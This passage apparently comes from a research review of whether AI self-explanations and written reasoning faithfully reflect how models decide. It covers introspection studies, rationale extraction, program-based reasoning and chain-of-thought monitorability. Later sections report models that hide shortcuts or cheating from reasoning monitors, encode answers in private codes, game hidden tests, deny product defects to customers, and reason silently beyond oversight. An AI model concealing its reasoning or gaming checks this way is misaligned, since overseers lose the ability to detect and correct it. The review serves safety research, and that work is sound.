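Training the models to write free explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy in attributing its answer to a planted hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. For other behaviour, the researchers checked whether an explanation helped a second language model predict the effect of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Imitation may be part of the cause here too, since the models learned from explanations that the investigating agent wrote and the researchers did not treat as fully reliable.

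### Predicting an answer or knowing its cause

A model can predict its own behaviour without any insight into what caused it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation of those states, not just from the ordinary computation that uses them. A rule that prints a warning whenever activations become unusually large could detect tampering reliably, but it would meet only the first condition.

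They found that two well-known kinds of experiment fall short. In one, language models had to predict categories that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time when the category reflected how strongly it favoured a known fact over a contradiction in the prompt. A simple classifier given only two names from the example, such as France and Rome, was right 57% of the time. In the other, models had to detect whether researchers had added a concept to their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B appeared to do this, but they also reported an added concept when the prompt just told them to be obsessed with one.

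Singh and colleagues deliberately tested models without explanation training, so these failures do not directly apply to the models of Guo and colleagues, but the argument about causes does. A model asked what it would answer without a hint could work through the question as if the hint were absent and report the result. This self-simulation would explain the shared computation in the patching experiment, and it could produce correct predictions even if the model did not represent why the hint mattered. Guo and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that their models have complete access to the models' own internal computations.

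For many purposes, it is enough for a model to predict its own behavior correctly. If a loan applicant asks whether the lender's model would have approved the loan had the form not mentioned religion, the applicant needs the right answer, however the model arrives at it. But the applicant has to think to ask about religion, and the lender could answer the question more reliably by rerunning the application without it. Self-explanations would add the most where no such check exists. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, and editing the prompt can't cleanly remove a suspicion that isn't stated there.

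Researchers dispute whether models have even privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models without special training to predict things such as the fifth word of a reply they had not yet written. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The researchers treat this as knowledge of what a model will do, and did not test whether models know their own internal mechanisms.

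Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage after training. The coupled model described its own behaviour correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a fresh copy of the original Qwen trained on the coupled model's explanations. But the copy was a poor outside observer, because it too had begun to describe its own behaviour rather than the coupled model's.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither showed any sign of privileged access.

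If that result holds for larger models, a lender would have little reason to alter its loan model to get this kind of explanation. It could train a separate explainer on the same experiments and avoid the risk of changing the loan model's decisions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for a reward model, a network that scores a language model's replies. The explainer proposes a feature that may raise the score, such as a friendly tone. The method then adds the feature to a low-scoring reply, removes it from a high-scoring one, and has the reward model score both again. It uses the explanations whose predictions come true to train the explainer and leaves the reward model's weights unchanged.

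## What changes when the answer has to be computed from the written reasoning?

If a system computes its answer from text it has already written, an experimenter can edit that text and see whether the answer changes. How much the answer depends on the text varies with the design. The component that produces the answer may receive only a few selected words, or it may be an ordinary interpreter running a program that the model wrote. Most language models are much less constrained by their written reasoning, because they can still use the original question when they answer.

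### Answering from a few selected words

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together to predict ratings from beer reviews. The generator reads the whole review and selects some of its words as the rationale. The encoder predicts the rating from the rationale alone. For a beer with five stars for its look, the generator should pick out a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

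Nobody tells the generator which words to select. Training reduces

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where y is the true rating, ŷ is the encoder's prediction, and zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if it does not. The generator pays λ₁ for every word it selects and λ₂ for every switch between selected and unselected words, so it learns to prefer short phrases. Six consecutive words from the middle of a review cost 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, while six scattered words cost 6λ₁ + 12λ₂.

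A review of average length, about 145 words, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few selections for each review and made those that did better on the training objective more likely. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) says this can make the training signal very noisy, because training tries so few of the possible selections.

To check the rationales, Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence. When the task was to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words the encoder selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a method based on attention. For palate, the encoder's figure was 80.2%. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), predictions from the rationales were about as good as predictions from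 the full text, although the rationales usually contained no more than 30% of it.

This design belongs in the lower right cell of the grid because the requirement shapes the weights and the encoder receives only the selected words. The generator, however, receives the whole text. In a loan application, it might select "missed two payments" only when it detects elsewhere in the text that the applicant belongs to a particular religion. The refusal would depend on the missed payments, as the rationale indicates, but the rationale would not show why the generator selected those words for this applicant and not for others.

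### A selection that gives away the answer

The encoder may not even rely on the meaning of the selected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that computes the answer itself and encodes it in its selection, choosing the first word of the text when the answer is no and the last word when it is yes. The encoder can then answer perfectly by checking which position was selected. This rationale does well on every part of the training objective because it is as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't explain the answer.

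The selection acts as a private code. A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, so almost any selection can carry it. Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained networks. One review described a beer as really cloudy, with lots of sediment, and compared it to swamp water. From this review, a generator that first predicted the rating and then selected words to support it chose a full stop with the word "looks", and the word "no" twice.

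Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the words that the generator left out. The generator pays a penalty of

max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

where L_p is the loss of the network that sees the selected words, L_c is the loss of the one that sees the rest, and h is a required margin. If the generator selects only a first or last word, all the real evidence is among the leftovers. Both losses are then close to zero, and the generator pays about h. It can avoid the penalty by moving the evidence into the rationale. With this addition, the selection for the cloudy beer became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

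Yu and colleagues prove that any selection minimizing their loss is sufficient and compact, and leaves little useful evidence in the other words. Training may not find such a selection. The proof also concerns the information in the words, not the encoder's use of it, so an encoder could still respond to a pattern in the selection without using the evidence there. Changing "cloudy" to "clear" and rerunning the encoder would test more directly whether it uses that evidence.

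### Reasoning as a program

A program leaves less room for this kind of code because the software that runs the program isn't trained. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes one example, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023. A language model translates the question into a formal language, such as Python or the logic language Datalog, and ordinary software then runs the translation to get the answer.

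Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. An applicant earns 4,000 a month and pays 600 a month on one loan and 3,600 a quarter on another. The model might write:

```
income = 4000
payments = 600 + 3600 / 3
ratio = payments / income
decision = "refuse" if ratio > 0.4 else "approve"
```

The interpreter computes payments of 1,800 and a ratio of 0.45, so the decision is to refuse. It has no access to the application, and Python defines what each symbol means. Anyone can change a number and rerun the program to see exactly how the decision depends on that number.

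If the model had divided the quarterly payment by 4 instead of 3, the payments would have come to 1,500 and the ratio to 0.375, and the system would have approved the applicant. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design with logic solvers, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. That condition is too strict in one respect, because a program that misdescribes the applicant's finances still shows accurately how the system reached its approval, and a reader can find the mistake in the program's second line.

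The translation itself remains as opaque as any other model output. The program doesn't show why the model wrote 4, or whether it would have made the same mistake for an applicant of a different religion. The model could also reach a decision before writing the program, then write one that produces that decision. It could do this by leaving out a debt or, in the extreme case, by writing only `decision = "refuse"`, and the interpreter would run that program as faithfully as any other.

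*Logic-LM* presented the division of labour as a way to move step-by-step deduction out of the language model, so that the model could focus on representing the problem. This helped considerably in 2023, but models have since become much better at calculating unaided, and the stronger reason to use a program now is that someone can check it. The approach also works only for problems that a formal language can express. It is easy to write Python code that computes a debt ratio, but not code that decides whether an applicant's explanation for a missed payment is believable.

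### When the model can solve the problem silently

Free written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, has no such limit on subject matter, but its hold on the answer is much weaker. The probability of an answer is

P(answer | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(answer | x, z)

where x is the question and z runs over all the reasoning texts that the model might write. Suppose the model refuses a loan with probability 0.9 after writing that the debt is high, and with probability 0.1 after writing that it is manageable. The text then matters a great deal. If the probability is 0.9 after either text, the model has in effect decided from the application alone, and the reasoning is decoration.

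Cheah and colleagues call this dependence causal faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to report what drove the decision. A text can have the first property without the second. For example, a model might write "the debt is high" because of an applicant's religion and then refuse the loan because of what it wrote.

Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. The survey that describes Lyu and colleagues' method also covers an early experiment of this kind. The effect of the mistakes varied widely between tasks, and larger models tended to rely less on their reasoning. When the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected for it.

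Whether the written reasoning matters depends largely on whether the model needs it. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* summarises a replication across eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint required a real calculation, they wrote it out. A hint such as "the answer is B" can affect a model without leaving any trace in its reasoning, whereas a hint that the answer is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4 is harder to use without writing out the calculation.

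If a model is good enough at mental arithmetic, its written reasoning would not show that it used even the harder hint. The safeguard therefore weakens as models improve, even if the required format stays the same. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down improves as a model gets better at predicting text during its initial training, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a separate ability, the model's control over what its written reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

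draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. This is awkward for developers, because better text prediction is the main purpose of initial training. They could hardly give it up to keep the reasoning necessary.

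Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese press report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. The institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

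### Grading the reasoning

Grading written reasoning during training can also make it less reliable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to detect in its reasoning.

If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. If it can take the shortcut without writing about it, leaving out the mention avoids the penalty and keeps whatever reward the shortcut brings.

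Grading the reasoning does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure and still aims to avoid the practice. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

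*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies rewards as harmful or harmless by how the reward for the written reasoning interacts with the reward for the output. If the computation that produces high-scoring reasoning also leads to a better answer, training strengthens useful reasoning. If the two rewards conflict, training can make the reasoning harder to monitor. In one of the test tasks, a model has to track a series of coin flips. Writing down the state of the coin helps the model get the answer right, so a reward for reasoning that never mentions the coin would conflict with the task. The classification predicted which pairs of rewards would make the reasoning harder to monitor, both in this task and in another that involved planting backdoors in code.

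By this account, penalising mentions of shortcuts is a bad approach because the penalty is based only on the text, so omitting a shortcut improves the score whether or not the model took it. A reward for text that matches the model's behaviour would favour mentioning the shortcut whenever the model took it. Rewards for faithful self-explanations apply the same principle to text written after the answer.

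### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Training on answers alone sometimes makes a model's written reasoning match its behaviour more closely. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies this effect in models trained on problems with checkable answers and finds that it depends on the training data. Other researchers train models directly to connect the two. Cheah and colleagues describe an earlier method called FRODO, in which one module learns to prefer valid chains of reasoning over deliberately wrong or irrelevant ones, and another has a loss that makes the answer depend on the chain.

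Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for being informative about whatever the model does next. They sample several reasoning texts for the same prompt, each with its own output, and give each text a reward of

r = (1 / |o|) [ln p(o | x, z) − ln p̄(o | x)]

where o is the output that followed reasoning z, |o| is its length in tokens, and p̄ is the average probability of that same output across all the sampled texts. Take the model that refuses a loan with probability 0.9 after one text and 0.1 after another. If it writes the first text and refuses, the average is 0.5 and the reward for a one-token output is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both texts, the reward is zero. No one has to decide in advance what the reasoning should mention, and no monitor takes part in the training for the model to learn to fool.

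The obvious way for the model to cheat is to write in a private code, in which "the weather is mild" comes to mean "refuse". To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's outputs after a given text can differ from the original model's. If the original model did not refuse loans after remarks about the weather, training penalizes the new one for doing so. The model can still write different reasoning, which may change its behavior.

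One experiment began with a small model that had learned to cheat by writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, while keeping this out of its reasoning. A separate monitor read only the reasoning and tried to spot the cheating.

| Further training | Programs that cheated | Programs that worked | Cheating programs flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
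| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Cheating became much less common, though the monitor still missed most of what remained. The share of all programs with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to about 17%. Longer reasoning does not explain the result, since rewarding length alone barely helped. Without the limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised five times as many false alarms, and far fewer programs worked.

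Anwar and colleagues then had one version of the model write code from the other version's reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new reasoning, and the original model also wrote correct code when given that text. This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the code through the ordinary meaning of its text, not through a new encoding.

Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers and to hide the strategy in its reasoning. After training, it denied defects in 24.5% of conversations about defective products, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. In both experiments, much of the gain came from changed behaviour. A lender that used this training only to read its loan model's reasoning more reliably might also change the model's decisions.

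### Informative text that the answer may not need

The same study measured how often reasoning affects the answer. Anwar and colleagues cut reasoning texts off at successive points, had the model continue from each, and looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, only 41.9% of the reasoning texts by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one such passage. Yet when a language model rated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on similar questions for completeness and clarity, the average score was about 3.8 out of 4.

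The gap is an unusually clear case of written reasoning that reads well but has little visible effect on the answer. It may be smaller than it looks, because many small effects could add up to a large one, and the model may have given some answers a probability near 1 before it wrote any reasoning. In the second case, though, the written reasoning does not constrain the answer.

Training for informative reasoning raised the share from 41.9% to between 43.4% and 45.5%, depending on how much the outputs could change. For a version that had learned to keep its reasoning short, the share rose from 37.4% to as much as 41.9%. These changes are all well within the margin of error. On ethical judgements with a hint that favoured one answer, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 24% to 32%, again with overlapping margins of error, while its reasoning became about twice as long.

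In three tests with harmful requests, training made a different model's reasoning a better predictor of whether its final response would be safe, but did not increase the measured effect of the reasoning on the response. Prediction improved because the model's partial reasoning less often contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then did not carry out. Having fewer such false alarms helps a monitor, even if the response would have been the same without the reasoning.

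Anwar and colleagues have not yet established whether such gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it out. RECAP is a discouraging precedent. It produced readable activations, but most of that gain disappeared quickly once ordinary training resumed.
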